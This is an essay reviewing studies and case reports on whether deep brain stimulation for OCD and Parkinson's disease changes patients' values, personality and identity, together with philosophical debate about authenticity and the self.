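People seem to think that musical taste matters a good deal to who they are, though swapping one singer for another wouldn't normally count as a change of values. In *The Aesthetic Self*, Fingerhut, Gomez-Lavin and colleagues (2021) asked 359 German adults to imagine one change in themselves and rate how far they would still be the same person, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Losing one's religious faith averaged 4.12, moving from classical music to pop 3.81, switching from a liberal to a conservative party 3.30, and going off spicy food 2.48. Earlier studies had found that changes in taste had little effect on perceived identity. The survey also measured only what people imagine about identity, and someone can feel that the music they like is part of who they are without being willing to give up much for it.

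In another of the experiments, which is closer to Mr. B.'s case, people judged that starting to care about music or art after being indifferent to it would change them more than a change of taste would. Mantione and colleagues say that music had never been important to Mr. B. before. If so, he gained a new interest as well as a new favourite, and an interest that someone pursues for years begins to look like a minor value. But Adrian told his interviewer that he used to listen to his old favourites "a lot", so he may have cared about music more than the case report suggests.

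The case would matter beyond musical taste if stimulation had changed what the patient found rewarding in general. People get satisfaction from the company of friends, a spouse's good opinion or keeping a promise, and this affects how they treat each other. If those things became less rewarding to someone, he might give them less weight in his choices, which would be a change in his moral and personal values.

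Some evidence suggests effects beyond music. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* describes a 47-year-old woman with OCD who also had electrodes in the accumbens. Seven months after surgery she gave up smoking without any craving, and at two years her weight had fallen from 107 to 71 kilograms. But the time she spent on obsessions and compulsions had also dropped from 20 hours a day to less than one, which could have given her the energy to change other habits. Her case also provides no evidence about how she treated other people.

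### Eighteen patients and the people around them

The interviews with Adrian and 17 other patients come closer to these moral and personal concerns. All 18 had stimulation of the accumbens for OCD at the same Amsterdam hospital. *Becoming more oneself* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) reports what they said when asked whether they had changed as a person. De Haan, a philosopher who wasn't involved in their treatment, talked to each of them for one to three hours, between six months and several years after surgery. She deliberately didn't define what changing as a person meant, which also kept philosophers' theories of the self out of her question. She sorted the transcripts by theme, working mostly from the patients' own words.

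Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they hadn't changed, and one said she had become less herself. A woman called Lea (the names are pseudonyms) said her compulsions used to come first, with her behind them, and that now "it is actually Lea who is at the foreground". Some of the 13 still found particular changes alien. The woman who felt less herself had a shorter temper and could no longer do several things at once, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was new. Until doctors changed the stimulator's settings, she also had a much stronger sex drive, which felt to her as if someone else were standing next to her.

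The researchers chose patients for the variety of their experiences, so 13 out of 18 isn't an estimate of how common the feeling is. They also had no comparison group, and patients who recovered some other way might have given much the same answers. Van Westen, Rietveld and Denys report in *Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise* (2019) that patients are also often unaware at first of quite pronounced changes in their symptoms. Adrian realised he had changed completely only when someone pointed it out, minutes after the current came on.

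One patient's older sister was delighted to see again the cheerful, mischievous boy she had grown up with, but several patients said their partners liked the changes much less than the patients did. Adrian believed he had become the man he would have been if he hadn't developed OCD at 13. His wife was glad he suffered less, but felt he wasn't the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he was annoying people. With friends, he talked at length about research on brain stimulation and asked little about their lives. Trying other stimulator settings brought his compulsions back at once.

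It is hard to say which of them was right. Adrian had never been an adult without OCD, so he had no earlier healthy adult self to compare with. He pointed to habits he now shared with his father, but anyone looking for such a likeness could probably find one. His wife compared him with the man she had married, who already had OCD.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that the patients behaved and expressed themselves differently but kept the same convictions and moral outlook. Several patients said they held the same opinions as before but now dared to voice them. But the researchers relied on what patients told them and didn't measure values, and one of their cases fits the conclusion badly. Janet used to put keeping a friendship ahead of her feelings about a friend's behaviour. After treatment she spoke her mind, lost friends and felt much less interest in other people. She didn't like this,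 but she thought it was who she really was, because OCD had made her adapt to others too much.

Janet seemed to have come to value friendship less, but some of her earlier devotion to her friends may have been fear of displeasing them. The 2015 paper suggests that many of the changes patients described were effects of losing their anxiety. Switching Janet's stimulator off for a week probably wouldn't show whether her values had changed. If she began to look after her friends again, her anxiety would most likely have returned too, and nobody could tell whether she was acting out of anxiety or because she valued the friendships more.

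## A study of 49 patients and the traits they feared losing

Cases like those of Mr. B. and Janet can't show how often stimulation changes what people care about, because that requires choosing patients before their outcomes are known. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that did so at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Before surgery, the researchers asked people with Parkinson's disease which of their own characteristics they most feared losing. After surgery, few patients reported losing any of these characteristics, and many thought they had more of them than before.

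### Three traits named in advance

The team approached 58 consecutive patients whom the clinic had approved for DBS. Four couldn't take part because they had no care partner (a spouse, child, friend or someone else close to them). Of the other 54, 52 joined, an unusually high share that makes it likely the sample resembled the clinic's patients in general. Three patients and their care partners later dropped out, leaving 49 pairs. The patients were 62 on average and had been diagnosed about nine years earlier. Nine in ten had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus.

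Each patient named three characteristics. The most common were cheerful or sociable ones, such as humour, optimism and friendliness. Mental abilities and virtues such as integrity, faith and loyalty to family came next. Patients then marked a point on a line to show how strongly they displayed each characteristic, and their care partners separately rated the same three in the same way. Both repeated the ratings 6 and 12 months after surgery.

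The average rating rose among both patients and care partners, though the evidence is stronger for the patients. For the care partners, the paper gives a probability below 0.001 of seeing such a rise if nothing had really changed. But the test statistic printed beside it, 6.7, corresponds to a probability of about 0.01 or 0.03, depending on how the team set up the test. This is much weaker evidence, though it still suggests a real rise.

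Merner and colleagues also looked at individual patients, counting a change as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) between the first session and the six-month one. By this rule, 27 of the 49 patients changed. There were 38 increases in 23 of them and five decreases in the other four. The care partners' ratings showed 37 increases in 21 patients and five decreases in four.

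| Kind of characteristic | Patients reporting less | Patients reporting more | Partners reporting less | Partners reporting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (loving, kind, generous) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Virtues (integrity, loyalty, faith) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Self-regulation (hard-working, independent) | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Cheerful or sociable | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Mental ability | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
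| Physical ability | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

Patients and partners can't have been describing all the same losses, even though their totals look almost identical. They could agree on three at most, because the patients' losses of a virtue and of a physical ability match none of the partners' answers. The first two rows of the table are the closest to values. One patient reported losing some of a virtue, and one partner thought the patient had become less kind, loving or generous. Most of the other losses look more like changes in ability or mood.

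### How much four in 49 leaves open

Four in 49 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 19.6%. If the true rate were 2.3%, only one sample of this size in 40 would include four or more such patients, and if it were 19.6%, only one in 40 would include four or fewer. The true rate of losing a prized characteristic could plausibly be one patient in 50 or one in five, which are very different risks for someone deciding whether to have the operation. Such losses could even be as common as mania was in the French series, where 16% of patients developed it.

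It's possible that none of the four patients really lost anything, because people don't mark exactly the same point on a line twice. The patients' average ratings at 6 and 12 months had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If single ratings were that consistent, we might expect inconsistency alone to push about 4% of them down by a standard deviation, which is about six of the 147 ratings. The team found five such falls. This calculation is rough. Single ratings are probably less consistent than averages, which would make chance falls more common, but a general rise in the ratings would make them rarer.

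On the other hand, a real loss slightly smaller than a standard deviation wouldn't count. Merner and colleagues acknowledge that their simple statistical threshold may not match what matters to patients. They also applied it only at six months, so the count of four leaves out anything that went wrong later in the year.

### Reasons the ratings might rise anyway

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no untreated comparison group, so some of the rise in ratings may come from hope. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) describe early results from the same project in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*. Patients thought that their most valued characteristics had weakened since they became ill. Those approved for DBS expected to get closer to their old selves, while patients at earlier stages of the disease expected further decline.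 After surgery, the ratings in the 2024 study did approach the level that patients remembered from the past. Merner and colleagues think it unlikely that patients were just justifying their decision to have surgery, because 6 or 12 months had passed. That delay is weak evidence, since people can want a brain operation to have been worthwhile for much longer than a year.

Some of the rise probably reflects real recovery. A woman who is less stiff and sleeps better may well joke more and be more patient with her family. But recovery can also hide a loss caused by the stimulation. If stimulation lowers a man's patience by 10 points on a 100-point scale while relief from his symptoms raises it by 20, he will record a gain of 10, and his score won't show that the stimulation itself made him less patient.

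Merner and colleagues found no correlation between the rise in ratings and the improvement in movement, which counts against the idea that people rated themselves higher just because they moved better. But a study of this size can reliably detect only a fairly strong correlation. The measure of improvement was also a poor guide to how much easier patients' daily lives had become. It compared patients without medication before surgery, when their average movement score was 42, with patients on both medication and stimulation afterwards, when it was 12. Before surgery they normally took medication, which already brought their average down to 18.

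Letting patients choose the characteristics has a clear advantage, because a standard questionnaire may leave out the one a patient cares about most. But an abnormally raised mood would also increase humour, sociability and energy. The Australian patient who later became manic would probably have counted as a success in this study six months after his operation, when he was enjoying company and no longer felt depressed.

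The method also can hardly detect new traits, because before surgery nobody thinks to name "not being a gambler" or "not despising my wife" as a characteristic they fear losing. The team did ask one broader question, about how far the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions had stayed the same since the first symptom of the disease. The answer might reflect a new trait, but only if the patient has noticed it, and an overall score can't show what changed. The team also gave patients and partners standard questionnaires, including one designed to detect disinhibition and apathy, but the 2024 paper doesn't report the results.

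Finally, the ratings measure how strongly a person displays a characteristic, not quite how much the person values it. A man can lose his temper more often and still think patience is important. An earlier study by the Cleveland team came closer to measuring values. Patients ranked their goals for life after surgery, such as continuing to work or going to a grandson's football games, and ranked them again within three months. Kubu and colleagues conclude that "DBS did not change what participants value most". They describe the changes in ranking as subtle, and their evidence is that these changes had no significant correlation with patients' progress towards the goals. But this shows only that progress didn't cause the changes. Most patients did reorder their goals somewhat, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether stimulation contributed.

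### When relatives notice more than patients

Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) reported less comforting results from Oslo in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*. They gave 40 patients personality questionnaires before surgery and again after three months of stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Close relatives also filled in the questionnaire on impulsiveness. According to the relatives, the patients had become worse at thinking before acting, with the average score for "lack of premeditation" rising from 20.8 to 24.5. The patients' own average score rose only from 22.2 to 23.5, which could easily be chance.

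This study is thin evidence that relatives see what patients miss, though people often cite it for that. The team added the impulsiveness questionnaire partway through, so only 17 relatives and 20 patients completed it both times. The change in relatives' ratings was statistically significant and the change in patients' ratings wasn't, but this doesn't show that the two groups disagreed. When Pham and colleagues compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference on any part of the questionnaire, so patients and relatives may have noticed the same small change.

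The team also ran 17 before-and-after tests on the three questionnaires, and three gave a significant result. The other two were falls in persistence and in "self-transcendence", which covers spirituality and a sense of connection with things beyond oneself. With 17 tests, we should expect about one false positive. A strict correction would require a probability below 0.003 for each test, and the smallest in the study was 0.006. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false positives but consider their results fairly robust.

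In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues asked 17 patients with DBS, 15 with a pump that delivers levodopa into the intestine, and a close relative of each to look back and say how the patient had changed. In the DBS group, 12 patients and 13 relatives reported that the patient had become less outgoing. Patients and relatives disagreed about agreeableness, which includes warmth, helpfulness and trust. Eight of the 17 patients thought theirs had increased, while seven relatives thought the patient's had decreased (the paper's abstract gives four relatives, not seven).

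This disagreement is about something close to a value, but the study is weak evidence. The patients had to recall what they were like years earlier, typically four years in the DBS group. A trait counted as increased if the answers summed to more than zero, so changing one answer out of nine could change whether agreeableness counted as increased or decreased. Fewer than half of the 67 patients originally invited took part, and only 8 of the 17 DBS patients thought their movement had improved, so dissatisfied patients may have been more willing to reply. Most importantly, the pump patients, who had no electrodes in their brains, had changed as well. Two thirds of them said they had become less conscientious, and nearly three quarters of their relatives agreed.

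Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments for Assessing Complex Personality-Related Changes*, cite another study in which 22% of patients but 44% of caregivers reported a change in the patient's personality. The higher figure may not be the true one, even though many patients don't notice their own hypomania, because relatives have their own reasons for seeing change. A wife who has run the household for ten years may find her husband selfish when he starts to make decisions again. She has to guess at his motives, which he knows better, but he may not notice how he behaves. When the two disagree, at least one of them is missing something, and a questionnaire can't show which. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because couples talk to each other.

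Interviews give a better idea of what the relatives mean. In the study *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family members said the patient had become more selfish, impatient or impulsive. Some of these changes disappeared within months, but others lasted. Some were stronger versions of traits that had already appeared during the disease.

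### Smaller rewards now, larger ones later

Questionnaires depend on what people notice and are willing to say. Researchers can avoid this problem by having patients make choices. Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016), in *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, tested whether stimulation makes people favour immediate rewards. This preference is closer to values than reaction speed is, because it reflects how much people weigh their future.

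The team in Düsseldorf recruited 40 patients who had been receiving stimulation for at least three months. They randomly assigned each patient to one of four groups, with stimulation on or off and medication on or off. Neither the patient nor the experimenter running the session knew whether the stimulator was on. Each patient made 66 choices between some money immediately and €20 or €30 in three, six or nine months. The team then paid each patient according to one of their choices, picked at random, to give them a reason to answer honestly.

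From these choices the researchers estimated how quickly money lost value to a patient as the delay grew. In the standard model, a reward of A euros after T months feels worth

A / (1 + kT)

euros now, where a higher k means more impatience. The averages correspond to a k of about 0.19 with stimulation on and 0.11 with it off. So €20 in six months would feel worth about €9.40 to a typical patient with stimulation on, and €11.90 to one with it off. Patients with stimulation on took the smaller, immediate sum 33 times out of 66 on average, compared with 27 times for the others.

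Both differences are in the direction of impatience, but patients varied so much that chance could easily explain them. Seinstra and colleagues also calculated the probability that stimulation had no effect. Starting from even odds, they got between 73% and 81%, depending on the measure, which favours no effect by only about three or four to one. They excluded eight patients who often gave senseless answers, such as preferring nothing now to €20 later, which left 18 patients with stimulation on and 14 with it off. They conclude with some confidence that any short-term effect would be negligible, but their sample seems too small to justify that confidence.

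The experiment could also have missed slow changes, however many patients it included. The patients had been receiving stimulation for two and a half years on average, and the team tested them less than two hours after switching it off. If years of stimulation had slowly changed how someone weighs the future, an hour or so without current probably wouldn't change it back, just as it didn't end the Australian patient's mania.

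Stimulation has a clearer effect on people's ability to hold back a movement. In a 2026 study, *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, 19 patients had to respond to some signals and ignore others. With stimulation on, they reacted faster but also responded more often when they shouldn't have. The review *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* similarly reports that patients spend less time deliberating over decisions and sometimes choose badly as a result. But it also reports that gambling, compulsive shopping and similar disorders become less common after surgery. These findings are consistent if stimulation mainly shortens the pause before an action and leaves people wanting much the same things, which would be a loss of control, as in the Californian patient, rather than a change of values.

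### Moral judgement

*Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson's disease* (Ponsi, Scattolin and colleagues, 2021) reviews two experiments on moral judgement by an Italian group. In the first, patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus said whether they agreed with statements they read. Slow electrical activity in the nucleus increased more for statements that posed a moral conflict than for other statements. The group interpreted this as a response to conflict in general, since nothing suggested that the nucleus deals specifically with morality. In the second, the group compared patients' moral judgements with the stimulator on and off, and with those of patients who had no implant. Stimulation changed neither the judgements nor how quickly patients made them.

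Ineichen and colleagues cite a smaller study with the opposite result, in which 15 patients scored lower on a six-level scale of moral reasoning after surgery. The Italian comparison is better evidence about the effects of the current itself, because the on-off test holds the patient's disease constant. But neither study shows how patients behave, and a man who agrees that it's wrong to gamble away the family savings may still do it.

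Parkinson's disease and its drugs affect moral conduct even without brain stimulation. Ponsi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could win money by lying about whether they had guessed correctly, and patients with Parkinson's claimed fewer wins than healthy people did. In another study, patients made more selfish choices than healthy people when they imagined themselves in highly emotional dilemmas. Doctors associate pathological gambling with dopamine drugs, and patients who had developed it scored higher on questionnaire measures of lying than other patients did. A researcher who compared DBS patients only with healthy people could easily mistake any of these differences for an effect of the electrodes.

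### The dispute over whether DBS changes personality

Donatus Cyron, a neurosurgeon in Karlsruhe, thinks his profession has been slow to admit the problem. In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, Cyron (2016) writes that he has seen a considerable number of patients, his own and other surgeons', whose psychological symptoms offset their gains in movement. Some drove recklessly or treated their spouses with contempt. He thinks changes in moral competence, such as ignoring other people's rights, are perhaps the most profound effect and are easy for doctors to overlook. He writes that a scale that relies on the patient's own perception is "fated to miss" a failure to respond to other people's needs, because the patient doesn't perceive it.

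Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, worried about the opposite mistake. They argue that the idea that DBS alters personality and identity had gone unchallenged in the literature on the ethics of brain stimulation. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence of such changes. According to Kubu and colleagues' summary, 21 of 64 relevant papers identified changes in personality, and only eight of those provided significant evidence. In a later reply, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), Gilbert and colleagues point out that unfounded claims may frighten people into delaying or refusing a useful treatment.

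These positions conflict less than their tone suggests. Gilbert and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that DBS causes such changes, and Cyron could still be right that doctors have been using the wrong tools to look for them. Ineichen, one of the three sceptics, had argued two years earlier with other co-authors that standard tests could miss subtle changes in convictions and values, and that researchers almost never asked relatives. The 2020 reply calls the need for better instruments "beyond dispute". Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) offer a compromise in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, which is subtitled "Deflating, but not Bursting, the Bubble".

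Cyron's best evidence is that, in some patients, aggressive behaviour subsided within hours when doctors moved the stimulation outside the subthalamic nucleus, which makes the disease an unlikely cause. But he doesn't say how many patients he means, and a surgeon hears less from families who noticed nothing than from those with complaints. His argument about scales explains why a study might miss moral change, but if we accept it as a reply to every negative result, no study could count against him. To test his view, researchers would have to measure something he expects to get worse, such as relatives' reports of contempt or records of dangerous driving.

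By contrast, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research trait by trait and found very little evidence of change. However, most of the studies were small and could have detected only large effects. The only randomised trial in the review had mixed results for extraversion, agreeableness and openness, which pointed, if anything, to a decrease. The same group produced the 2024 cohort study. It includes clinicians who treat DBS patients, so it has experience that philosophers lack, but also a reason to hope that the treatment is harmless. Cyron isn't a complete outsider either, since he has declared grants from companies for work on surgical planning systems.

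Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a change in personality. Kubu and colleagues argue that many reported changes are really side effects, because personality is enduring and doctors can usually remove these changes by adjusting the settings. But a reversible change can still last for years. If a man is contemptuous of his wife for five years because nobody adjusts his stimulator, she has to live with the change even though it could have been reversed. An adjustment also depends on someone recognising the problem and on the patient agreeing to it.

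### Disease progression and reduced medication

Both sides have trouble separating the effects of stimulation from those of two other things that change at about the same time. One is medication, because doctors usually cut the dose of dopamine drugs after surgery. In Oslo the average daily dose fell by almost half, and the number of patients taking dopamine agonists, the drugs most closely linked to compulsive gambling and similar behaviour, fell from 37 to 18 out of 40. Pham and colleagues reasonably argue that if the patients nevertheless became more impulsive, as their relatives thought, the drugs are an unlikely cause. But the lower doses could explain the fall in persistence, because a reduction in dopamine drugs can cause apathy, and an apathetic person gives up easily.

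Less medication can also make stimulation look safer than it is. If stimulation makes patients slightly more impulsive and the lower dose makes them slightly less so, a study that compares them before and after surgery may find no change. A 12-month study mentioned in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* compared DBS patients with patients who didn't have surgery. Compulsive behaviour became less severe soon after surgery, but lower doses of medication explained most of the drop, and in the long run the groups didn't differ significantly. Merner and colleagues don't report their patients' doses, so we can't tell how much changes in medication contributed to the higher ratings.

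The other is the disease itself, which continues to damage the brain after surgery. Wilt and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 40% of people with Parkinson's disease have depression or anxiety, and that between 17 and 70% have apathy. A husband who loses interest in his friends four years after his operation might have done so without it, but his family will remember the operation as the turning point. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises Australian interviews in which personality changes were most pronounced when they accompanied progression of the disease, and some families thought that DBS had brought back the person they used to know. Progression can also hide a benefit of surgery, because a stable rating is a good result for a patient who would otherwise have become steadily more withdrawn.

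An on-off test avoids both problems but misses slow effects. A before-and-after study can detect slow effects but can't show whether stimulation caused them. Researchers could address this by also following similar patients who are still waiting for surgery and collecting the same ratings from them and their relatives. Pham and colleagues considered such a comparison ethically difficult because suitable patients would also be candidates for the operation. But where a waiting list already exists, researchers could question the people on it without delaying anyone's treatment.

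## A patient who chose mania over immobility, and the debate about authenticity

A Dutch man with Parkinson's disease could walk when his stimulator was on, but he was manic and unable to make sound decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation to end the mania, he was lucid but couldn't leave his bed. While lucid, he chose to have the stimulation that made him manic and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Group studies don't help much here, because nobody doubted that stimulation had changed him. His doctors had to decide which state's wishes to follow, and that depends on what makes a person's wishes his own.

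### The choice

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) reports that the patient was a 62-year-old man who had had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus for three years when doctors admitted him to hospital. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, but adjusting the stimulation restored his normal mood, insight and judgement. It also made his movement symptoms so much worse that he was bedridden, and the doctors found no setting that left him both lucid and mobile.

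He could therefore live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulation was off. In that state he chose the psychiatric ward, and he went there under a legal commitment. His carers also arranged to turn the stimulation off periodically so that he could review his decision, as Horstkötter and de Wert (2020) explain in *Ethical Considerations*, a chapter for clinicians. Horstkötter and de Wert don't say what he decided on those occasions.

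Unlike the Australian patient who asked for his stimulator back and never accepted that he had been ill, the Dutch patient knew what he was choosing. His choice resembles a Ulysses contract, in which a person with a recurring psychiatric illness asks in advance for treatment that he expects to refuse once he is ill. But the Dutch patient, while he was well, asked for treatment that would make him ill. The usual reason for honouring such requests is that a clear-headed person should be able to overrule his own confused self. That reason applies to him too, although honouring his request leaves him confused indefinitely.

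His choice doesn't show that he thought well of his manic self. He had to choose between moving with mania and being immobile without it, and people accept bad side effects to avoid something worse. Horstkötter and de Wert don't give his reasons. He may have dreaded depending on nurses, or expected the ward to trouble him less once he was manic. He also decided while bedridden, when he was experiencing the immobility but only remembering the mania. He would have been better placed to choose while lucid and mobile, but his doctors couldn't make him both at once.

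### Approval before and after an edit

We can let a mind judge its own edit by asking, either before or after the change, whether it approves. Asking beforehand guards against edits that cause the mind to approve of them, as when an agent that has come to want to burn books is content with its new goal. Asking afterwards guards against ignorance, since someone who has had compulsions since childhood can't really know what life is like without them. Each answer can be yes or no, so there are four possible combinations.

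| Beforehand | Afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | A woman with OCD wants to lose her compulsions and is glad when they go |
| Approves | Disapproves | A man wants the same thing, then finds his empty days hard to bear |
| Disapproves | Approves | The miser Scrooge doesn't want the spirits to visit him, but is overjoyed at how they have changed him |
| Disapproves | Disapproves | A man with Parkinson's disease develops sexual urges that he never wanted and can't control |

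The last example, from Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu's *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (2017), is a real 70-year-old patient with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. After surgery he insisted that his partner satisfy him sexually, but once she had done so he was "back to his normal self" and recognised that he couldn't control the urges. His distress is a good reason to change the treatment, but it is also evidence that his values survived, because he still judged the urges by his old standards. If he had come to like them, he would have complained less, and there would have been more reason to worry about his values.

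A patient's disapproval after an edit doesn't always count against it either. Horstkötter and de Wert describe what ethicists call the burden of normality. A severe illness may rule out a job and a social life for years, and when treatment suddenly removes the illness, some patients don't know what to do with their time. Such a patient may have the life he always wanted and still be unhappy with the result because he hasn't yet learned how to live that way.

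In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge says he would "rather not" when he hears that three spirits are coming, but most readers are happy for him on Christmas morning. Pugh and colleagues also imagine a patient who becomes hypersexual under stimulation, no longer finds this abnormal and perhaps even endorses it. Like Scrooge, he might have objected to the change beforehand and approved of it afterwards, so we can't use those views to explain why we would be pleased about one change and alarmed by the other.

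Even approval both before and after an edit isn't enough. If an operation for tremor also made a man care less about his daughter, he could sincerely agree to it beforehand and sincerely be pleased with it afterwards without thinking about his daughter either time. The same distortion could also produce both approvals. A woman with severe anorexia might welcome an edit that strengthened her wish to be thin, and be just as pleased with it afterwards.

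The Dutch patient approved beforehand. His opinion while manic could hardly settle the matter, because his doctors didn't consider him competent in that state. The periodic reviews were a better test than his earlier approval or his manic opinion, because he could decide again, with a clear head, about a life he had already tried. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, recommend using the reversibility of DBS to obtain more authentic treatment preferences. They distinguish between a treatment that affects whether a patient can make decisions at all and one that affects which option he picks. The Dutch patient's treatment was the first kind. The second kind is harder to deal with, since a patient might be competent with stimulation on and off and still want different things. We can't simply trust what he says with the current off, because he may be ill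 without it, and some effects of stimulation outlast the current.

### Whether he was still the same person

Horstkötter and de Wert cite an interview study in which 19 of 29 patients with Parkinson's disease said they didn't recognise themselves as the same person after DBS surgery. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, explains that such statements could mean two very different things.

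Numerical identity concerns whether a person at one time and a person at another are literally the same person. On a biological view, they are if they are the same living human animal, so the Dutch patient obviously stayed the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a psychological account instead, based on direct connections across time, such as remembering an event, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Parfit called a person strongly connected over a day if he has at least half the minimum number of connections that nearly everybody has over any day. Continuity requires overlapping chains of strong connection. A patient could wake up with a third of his usual connections missing and still meet that threshold. Pugh thinks DBS is highly unlikely to disrupt numerical identity on either account.

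It matters that the manic man and the lucid man were the same person. If they had been two people, the lucid one would have sent somebody else to a psychiatric ward, and he wouldn't have owed the manic one's debts. Horstkötter and de Wert point out that even the most troubled patients compare their lives before and after surgery, which they couldn't do if they had lost all psychological connection to their past.

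Patients more plausibly mean narrative identity, which is who someone is in the everyday sense, including his character, his commitments and how he makes sense of his life. Mania can disrupt it without creating a new person. Authenticity is a separate question, because a man's story can be continuous even while he lives by values that aren't really his. Philosophers disagree about how to tell which values are his.

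### A true self to discover

According to the essentialist view, each of us has a true self, a core of lasting characteristics, and we live authentically if we find it and act on it. This would explain why many patients say they feel more themselves after treatment for OCD. They often hadn't felt that way for decades, so they can't have meant that they resembled who they were the year before. Pugh and colleagues also cite the philosophers Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope, who found that people with mental disorders often think in terms of a true self when deciding how to live.

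An essentialist would probably say that the Dutch patient's true self was the lucid one and that the mania covered it up. If so, he gave up an authentic life to be able to move, which could still have been reasonable, since authenticity isn't the only thing worth having. But an essentialist could also argue that being active was part of his true self, so lying in a nursing home would have been just as inauthentic.

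The main problem with this view is that nobody knows how to find a person's core. If a man has been withdrawn for ten years and becomes sociable under stimulation, either state might reflect his true self, and observing him more closely won't tell us which does. Many philosophers also doubt that people have a fixed essence.

The philosopher Neil Levy replies, and Pugh and colleagues agree, that people do have dispositions and talents that suit them to some lives better than others, but they can discover these without supposing that they can never change. They may even discover that they need to change a great deal. Witt and colleagues offer a version that would be easier to test. They think we should worry most about changes to a person's core attitudes, the ones on which the person's other attitudes rest. If a woman chose her job, her friends and her politics partly because she values honesty,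 losing that value would unsettle much of her life, whereas losing an interest in stamps would not. An interviewer could look for core attitudes more easily than for a hidden essence. But they show only how deep a change is, and a very deep change, like Scrooge's, may still be authentic.

Another approach is to rule out some values because of what they are. Jacinta Tan and colleagues argue that an anorexic patient's extreme desire for low weight is a "pathological value" and so can't be authentic. This gives doctors clear guidance. But some patients see their illness as part of who they are, and Tan's argument would let a doctor overrule them by citing the diagnosis alone.

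### A self that people create

Existentialists deny that there is a core waiting for us to find it. On their view, people make themselves by deciding which of their wishes to act on. The philosopher David DeGrazia holds that a project of self-creation is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. To be autonomous, it must meet three conditions:

1. The person chooses the project because he prefers it.
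2. He identifies with this preference, or is at least disposed to.
3. This identification doesn't come mainly from influences that he would find alienating if he thought about them carefully.

The Dutch patient's decision seems to fit this view well. Horstkötter and de Wert write that he had to decide what kind of person he wanted to be and what life he would lead from then on. His conduct while manic may not fit it. The stimulation produced his grandiose ideas, so they would fail the third condition if he found that influence alienating when he was lucid, and we can't be sure that he did. He chose the stimulation because the alternative was worse, which doesn't show that he was comfortable with what it made him do.

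Erler and Hope object that this kind of account doesn't help the people who need one. Someone struggling to work out which of her desires are authentic wants to know before she commits herself. Telling her that whatever she endorses after careful thought will be authentic assumes that her thinking is already sound.

The objection is even more serious if stimulation changes a man's values, because he will then use the changed values to decide whether to endorse the result, and he may well endorse it. DeGrazia's third condition is supposed to exclude such cases, but the man has to apply it himself, and stimulation may have altered what he finds alienating. A defender could answer that everyone reflects using values they already have, and that we can check a man's present judgement against what he has long cared about. That seems right, but it lets his past values count against his present choices,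 so the self is no longer purely something he creates.

### Identity as a story that other people have to accept

The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks that we create our identities by telling the story of our lives. She requires that the teller be able to explain the story, including why he does what he does, and that the story fit the basic facts about the world. She worries that DBS could violate both requirements. If the current directly caused a patient's new passions, he can't explain them by his earlier plans and experiences, and if he claims that they developed naturally, his story is false.

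Another philosopher, Françoise Baylis, replies that a patient can include his consent in the story. He can truthfully explain how he came to be as he is by saying that he agreed to have electrodes in his brain. On her relational view, a person's identity is the balance he reaches between how he sees himself and how others see him, and it never stops changing.

She therefore has three answers to the claim that DBS threatens identity. The claim is false if it depends on the self being fixed, because a life story has no set course for the treatment to disturb. It is misdirected if the threat is supposed to come from the electrodes, because the more serious threat to people with Parkinson's disease is how others treat those with disabilities. It is trivial if a threat is anything that greatly changes a person's life story, because marriage, bereavement and Parkinson's disease itself would then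 be threats too.

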